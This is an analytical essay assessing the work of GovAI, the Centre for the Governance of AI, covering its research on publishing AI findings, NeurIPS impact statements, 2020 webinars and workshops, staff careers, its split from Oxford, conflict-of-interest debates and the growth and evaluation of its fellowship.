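Toby Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* began from a dispute among AI researchers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Many critics cited a lesson from computer security. Experts in that field generally think secrecy about software flaws mostly helps attackers, so they favour publishing the flaws, usually after giving the software's maker some time to fix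 them.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why that lesson often holds for software. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and attackers may already have found it. Once the maker knows about the flaw, one team can write a fix and send it to every user. Publication pressures the maker to do this quickly. Attackers also learn from publication, but for most of them the information soon stops being useful.

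An AI paper can differ at each step. It may describe an ability that attackers wouldn't have developed for years. The weakness they exploit may lie in people instead of software, as when someone uses a language model to produce convincing propaganda. Gullibility can't be fixed with a software update. Programs that detect machine-written text may help, but only if developers keep improving them and readers use them.

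Shevlane and Dafoe therefore consider several factors instead of giving a general rule. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers or defenders are better able to use it. They also ask how many people would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to spread. For some AI research, these factors favour publication. A paper on how to trick an image classifier, for instance, may mainly help people trying to make classifiers more reliable. They conclude, in GovAI's summary, that researchers cannot assume that disclosure favours defence in AI as it often does in software.

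The yearly reviewer thought this argument was an important rebuttal to critics of OpenAI's caution. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was right about GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A company can use Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to decide what to investigate, but people can still disagree about almost every answer.

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in the GovAI report *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied the argument about publishing papers to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can correct a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. This makes the difference from software even greater. Seger and colleagues concluded that for some highly capable models the risks of publication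 may outweigh the benefits, and proposed other ways to give researchers access.

Many leading companies keep their weights private, but they also make money by selling access, so it is very hard to say how much the argument about misuse contributed. The argument clearly influenced GovAI's own later research, but an influence on companies is at best plausible. The comparison with software might also need revising, because disclosure favours defenders only if they can fix flaws and install the corrections fast enough. An AI system that made flaws much easier to find than to fix would make that less likely.

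### Ethics statements at NeurIPS

GovAI's work on the NeurIPS impact statements is the best example of it answering a question people were already asking. The new statements had to cover the ethical aspects of the research and its future consequences for society, and most machine-learning researchers had never written one. Carolyn Ashurst and six co-authors, including Dafoe and several others from GovAI, quickly published a guide to writing them.

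The guide advised even theoretical researchers to consider the effects of their work, and linked to further reading. The yearly reviewer admired its timing and found that it came up prominently in searches, which probably helps explain its 14,000 views. The requirement came before the guide, so GovAI could at most have changed how well authors met it.

Carina Prunkl, Ashurst and others assessed the requirement in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2021. They compared it with older schemes such as the ethics boards that approve experiments on people. Researchers had little guidance on what a good statement looked like and few reasons to take it seriously, and the effects of basic research are hard for anyone to predict. They still saw possible benefits, including stronger norms of responsibility. They recommended better guidance, more openness about how reviewers use the statements,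 incentives for researchers to take them seriously, and public debate about whether to keep the requirement.

For 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors answer questions about their paper, including whether they discuss possible harm to society and whether others can reproduce the results. They can answer that the question about harm doesn't apply and give a short reason, so the checklist requires less writing than the statement did. The conference still used a checklist in 2025 and rejected papers that left it out.

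It is unclear whether GovAI's work contributed to this change. The article came out shortly before the new checklist, and in December 2020 GovAI had helped organise a NeurIPS workshop on the subject, where one of the speakers was Iason Gabriel, an ethics adviser to the conference. That gave the researchers a way to reach the organisers. But the organisers had also watched thousands of authors struggle with the statements, and may have recognised the problem on their own.

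The most lasting product of this work may be a dataset that Ashurst, Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier released in November 2021. It contains the impact statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers at NeurIPS 2020. According to GovAI, it also records each paper's subject and the type and location of its authors' institutions. Other researchers can therefore compare, for example, how readily authors in companies and universities discuss the harm their work might do. The conference required these statements for only one year, so nobody can now collect a second set under the same conditions.

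## Webinars, fellows and staff

If most of the value of research lies in people, as Dafoe holds, then the short entries on events, fellows and staff in GovAI's 2020 report matter more than its long list of publications. They are also harder to assess than papers, because it takes years to see what becomes of a fellow. In the years since, GovAI has published enough for readers to follow some of the people from 2020.

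### Five webinars

In 2019 GovAI hosted public talks in Oxford by speakers such as the security expert Bruce Schneier. In 2020 it ran its talks online, and at the first webinar Dafoe greeted viewers from Portugal, Shanghai and Brazil. Two of the year's five webinars were about economics. In the first, Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle and Joseph Stiglitz discussed what the pandemic implied for AI. In the second, dated 7 October by the Oxford Talks page *Ben Jones*, the economists Ben Jones and Chad Jones asked whether AI would cause explosive growth or whether the world was heading for an "empty planet", with too few people to keep producing new ideas. The law professor Noah Feldman described Facebook's Oversight Board, and Margaret Roberts spoke on what censorship means for AI. Carles Boix and Tim Besley discussed technological change and the future of democratic capitalism.

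Dafoe promised sessions on cooperation between the United States and China, on AI and democracy, and on forecasting, according to the transcript of the first webinar, *COVID-19 and the Economics of AI*. Boix and Besley came close to covering AI and democracy, but judging by the titles, nobody covered the other two subjects that year.

Acemoğlu argued that American companies had been automating too much even before the pandemic. For about four decades after the Second World War, machines took over some tasks while companies created new ones for people at roughly the same rate, so demand for labour grew by about 2% a year. Over the next three decades, automation was 30% to 40% faster and the creation of new tasks 30% to 40% slower. Acemoğlu said this had several causes but explained only one, a tax system that taxes wages but barely taxes software and equipment. Companies therefore have a reason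 to replace a worker even when the machine is hardly any better.

Stiglitz expected the pandemic to make this worse, because robots don't catch the virus and don't have to keep their distance. Coyle was more concerned with what AI can't do. A model trained on past behaviour fails when people suddenly behave differently, so she doubted how far governments should rely on such models in a crisis. Acemoğlu also said he had partly changed his mind about privacy. He had seen data collection by companies and governments as a threat to democracy, but now he thought contact tracing justified it, as long as much stronger privacy protection followed. GovAI's researchers made a related argument in the *Washington Post* that year, proposing contact-tracing apps designed to control exactly who learns what.

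Feldman's webinar was closer to GovAI's main subject. He had come up with the idea of a kind of supreme court for Facebook, which would make binding decisions about what users may post. In GovAI's transcript, *The Design of Facebook's Oversight Board*, he suggests that AI companies could borrow a different institution, the review boards at universities and hospitals that approve or forbid experiments on people. A lender, for instance, could show such a board the secret algorithm it uses to judge borrowers. The board would keep the details confidential but tell the public whether the lender had tested the algorithm for discrimination. Feldman thought companies might accept a board with a real veto out of self-interest, because approval from a board that couldn't refuse would reassure nobody.

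The law professor Gillian Hadfield replied that such bodies are slow, expensive and drawn from an elite, while Facebook removes billions of posts a year. She wanted ways to involve far more people, probably with the help of AI. Feldman accepted the criticism but pointed out that democracies haven't solved the problem of participation either, recalling the online vote in which the British public chose Boaty McBoatface as the name for a ship.

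Both transcripts are worth reading, but the field-building model is about relationships, which are harder to credit to the webinars. Hadfield spoke at GovAI's workshop on cooperative AI that December, and in 2023 she co-authored a GovAI-led paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems. Stiglitz returned for another webinar in 2021. However, Dafoe had introduced Hadfield as a longtime friend of the centre, and Stiglitz had already written a paper with Anton Korinek, the economist who moderated the first webinar. The series probably did more to maintain GovAI's network than to extend it. GovAI also used the webinars to recruit. Dafoe opened Feldman's session, which drew more than 90 people, by advertising jobs for researchers and a project manager.

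### The workshops

GovAI reached further outside its own network with the two workshops it helped organise at NeurIPS in 2020. The cooperative AI workshop accompanied the paper that led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and three of its eleven speakers had co-written that paper. Most of the others were computer scientists, but the political scientist James Fearon also spoke, which suited a field whose researchers hoped to learn from work on human conflict. Another speaker, William Isaac of DeepMind, had given a talk for GovAI in Oxford in 2019 and was on its list of affiliates when it relaunched as a nonprofit.

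The second workshop was about the wider effects of AI research, the subject of the conference's new impact statements. GovAI names 31 speakers, of whom only one, Miles Brundage of OpenAI, appears as an affiliate. The others included Timnit Gebru, then at Google, the writer Cathy O'Neil, and people from *Nature*, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Many worked on harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Longtermists and researchers on present harms often distrust each other, so bringing them together may have been more useful to a young field than another event for people already on good terms. GovAI doesn't record whether the two groups stayed in touch.

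The report describes the third workshop, held in January with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in a single sentence that doesn't mention speakers or results. Markus Anderljung of GovAI later became an adjunct fellow at CNAS, and in 2023 he and Paul Scharre, a senior staff member there, wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs* on how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Who came and who left in 2020

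The staff offer the clearest support for the field-building model, since several of them first came to GovAI as visitors. The political scientists Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart visited in 2019 and returned in 2020 as visiting senior research fellows. Eoghan Stafford came in 2020 as a visiting researcher. All three were on the core team when GovAI relaunched. Trager led a group, including Stafford, that builds formal models of strategic behaviour, and Barnhart led applied research. Korinek, who had also visited in 2019, led work on the economics of AI.

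As Dafoe's essay would lead one to expect, research visits drew established academics from other fields into AI governance, and they stayed in the field. Open Philanthropy's $450,000 grant very likely paid for these visits, and if so, it bought much more than the papers the visitors wrote in 2020. GovAI's *Team*, a 2025 list of staff and affiliates, shows Trager still leading work on international governance and Barnhart now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

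Jade Leung, who had helped found and lead the centre, left in 2020, and Alexis Carlier joined as project manager. Leung was GovAI's first doctoral graduate. Her thesis examined who had controlled earlier strategic technologies, such as aerospace and cryptography, as they matured. She went to OpenAI. In 2018 she had said that her group had no policy advice robust enough to offer for the near term, but by November 2025 she was the British prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems.

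Anderljung is an equally good example, and he never left for long. In 2020 he helped write GovAI's submission to the European Commission on its AI strategy, one of many the Commission received. He later spent time on secondment at the UK Cabinet Office. By the end of 2024 he was a vice-chair helping to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. He worked directly on the text about systemic risk, whereas it is hard to find any trace of the written submission's influence.

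GovAI's contribution to this is harder to judge. Leung co-founded the centre, so she and the centre shaped each other, and her years at OpenAI must also have mattered to the government. The affiliates are even weaker evidence of GovAI's influence. GovAI lists Hiski Haukkala, for instance, as secretary general of the Finnish president's office, but it already described him as a policy expert when he joined in 2019. He brought knowledge of government with him and didn't need the centre to give him access to government. Others moved out of policy, such as Toby Shevlane, who wrote about the dangers of publishing research and now runs a company that uses AI for forecasting.

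Dafoe's theory depends on people holding important posts and making good decisions in them. The careers are evidence only that people hold the posts.

### The break with Oxford

The largest change came after DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post in 2021. As GovAI explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford said that he could not hold both jobs, and that the centre would lose its status as an Oxford research centre without his Oxford appointment. GovAI chose to leave. It had already been considering becoming a nonprofit, which would have less paperwork and more freedom to start new programmes, and most of its members worked outside Oxford.

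Ben Garfinkel became acting director. He had been a founding member of the Yale group from which GovAI grew and later led FHI's research on AI governance. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, gave the new organisation a temporary legal home. GovAI raised $3.8 million during the year.

The announcement also said that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and laws on AI can affect Alphabet's share price, so the reader saw a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulating AI companies. The reader also wrote that Alphabet must try to maximise its share price, but later withdrew that claim as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The objection doesn't depend on the claim, because an employee has reasons to avoid embarrassing an employer,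 even one with no legal duty to put profit first.

GovAI agreed that such conflicts needed managing. It planned a board with no majority from industry, government or academia, and said that anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision, giving the example of a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behave. It added that most of its past work had been cautious and had rarely taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation.

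Recusal can keep a leader out of a decision, but it does little about research that nobody proposes because the leader might find it awkward. That was half of the reader's complaint. GovAI's point about its caution does little to answer it, since a centre that avoided the subject to please a company would also seldom take a view. But GovAI was already cautious before Dafoe's move, so DeepMind can hardly have caused the caution.

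By the relaunch, Dafoe's role had shrunk. GovAI called him its president and said he advised the organisation and worked on research projects, while Garfinkel led it. GovAI didn't say whether the objection had anything to do with the change. Dafoe also sat on the advisory board until 2024, when GovAI replaced it with a formal board of directors, and he is now only an affiliate.

GovAI also published a policy on conflicts of interest, in which it stated that it did not currently accept money from private companies. Forum readers welcomed this but wanted the statement to cover the future as well, since the hope of a grant can influence a researcher as much as the grant itself. One of them then noticed that the list of funders on the policy page was out of date. GovAI removed one donor's name from its 2021 review because the donor wished to remain anonymous. It confirmed only that the donor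 was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry, which outsiders cannot check.

GovAI's later work is better evidence than its rules. In 2023 its researchers led *Frontier AI Regulation*, which considers licences for the most advanced AI models and enforcement powers for regulators. In 2025 they criticised AI companies' plans to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a riskier model. A centre that was protecting Alphabet from regulation would be unlikely to publish either. Licences may hurt small companies more than Alphabet, however, and an outsider would struggle to spot a bias in the details. Still, the worst fear, that GovAI would avoid the subject of regulation, was wrong.

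Barnhart joined Dafoe at Google DeepMind, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* records that two senior staff members, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, left for Anthropic. GovAI counts such moves as successes because they put people who understand AI governance where decisions are made. The prospect of such moves also gives its researchers a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers, an incentive that a rule about board seats and donations doesn't address.

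### The fellowship, then and now

The GovAI Fellowship is a temporary placement for people entering the field. GovAI took five fellows from over 250 applications in 2019. For 2020 it reports seven fellows and an acceptance rate of around 5%, which implies about 140 applications. Applications therefore seem to have fallen by almost half, although GovAI presented the year as one of growth. The pandemic may have put off applicants who would have had to move to Oxford. GovAI had planned two groups of fellows, and the seven may have made up both or only one. It names all 31 speakers at its workshop on the effects of research but none of the fellows, so the report cannot be used to trace what they did next.

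The fellowship is now much larger, according to GovAI's figures. The last column below is calculated from the other two, except for 2020, when GovAI gave the rate but not the number of applications.

| Year | Fellows | Applications | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | over 250 | under 2% |
| 2020 | 7 | about 140 | about 5% |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 0.5% |

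GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 81 fellows for the year in its section on training, but 74 in Garfinkel's opening letter. Garfinkel specifies that he means the full-time fellowship, so the other seven may have been part-time, but GovAI doesn't explain the difference. Applications apparently fell for two years after the first fellowship and then rose sharply. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Garfinkel writes that they had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which means that there were fewer than 100 in about 2021.

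Most of that increase can't be due to GovAI's own work, because applications rose fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024 while the programme grew by half. Governments and the public had started to take AI seriously, and GovAI noticed more applicants who were mid-career or later. Dafoe had argued for building up expertise before decision-makers asked for it. When they did ask, GovAI had a training programme it could expand, whereas a centre that only produced papers would have had to start one from scratch. Bluemke had turned the programme from a loosely structured group of four into an organised course with supervisors, seminars and career advice.

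GovAI's spending grew from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. In 2025 it also moved its British office from Oxford to London and ran its first fellowship in Washington. It ended the year with 40 full-time staff, including visitors, and planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026. About 60% of its 2025 spending went on people, including fellows. GovAI doesn't publish the cost of a fellowship separately, so donors can't easily compare it with the cost of, say, funding a doctorate.

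### What the alumni figures can show

GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields, including AI safety. Employers of recent fellows include the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This is an impressive record for a three-month course, and the field-building model needs results like these.

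GovAI now picks about one applicant in 200. It looks for able people who are interested in AI governance and likely to do well in it, many of whom would have found a job in the field without its help. As it becomes more selective, its alumni will look better even if it teaches them nothing. If GovAI followed the 80 applicants who had come closest to getting a place, and found that 50% of them were working in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would have raised the share by about ten percentage points, not sixty. The true figure for these applicants could be 20% or 55%, and the value of the programme depends heavily on which it is.

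GovAI has tried to assess this by surveying alumni. In its first full survey, in 2024, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Alumni know details of their careers that outsiders don't, such as whether a supervisor introduced them to their employer. However, people who enjoyed a programme are more likely to answer its survey, and nobody can observe the career they would otherwise have had. It is also unclear what a 50% increase in impact would look like. Alumni attributed much of the benefit to the people they met, which may be the more useful result. It agrees with Dafoe's emphasis on networks and has led GovAI to organise more events for alumni.

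Lennart Heim came to a winter fellowship with limited experience, stayed for a year as a research scholar and then joined the staff. Within about two years he was a leading expert on governing AI through the computer chips it needs, and he left to lead a team at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government. GovAI describes him as "in many ways an advertisement" for its training. He is a better example of what the training can do than Leung or Haukkala, because he had little standing in the field when he arrived. But GovAI chose his case from dozens of fellows, so it is probably better than most.

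Even when a fellow gets a job entirely because of GovAI, the field may gain less than it seems. If the AI Security Institute would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the fellowship helped the fellow's career but not the institute. This matters less when employers can't fill their posts, and GovAI says that expertise inside key institutions is scarce. With 18,000 people applying for its fellowship, the shortage is presumably of experienced people rather than willing ones. A three-month course could plausibly give some of these applicants experience, though they would probably gain most of it in the jobs that follow.

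GovAI has built a database of what its alumni went on to do, and it could easily learn more by collecting the same information about applicants who just missed a place. A stricter test would be to draw lots among applicants the selectors rate equally and, a few years later, compare those who got a place with those who didn't.
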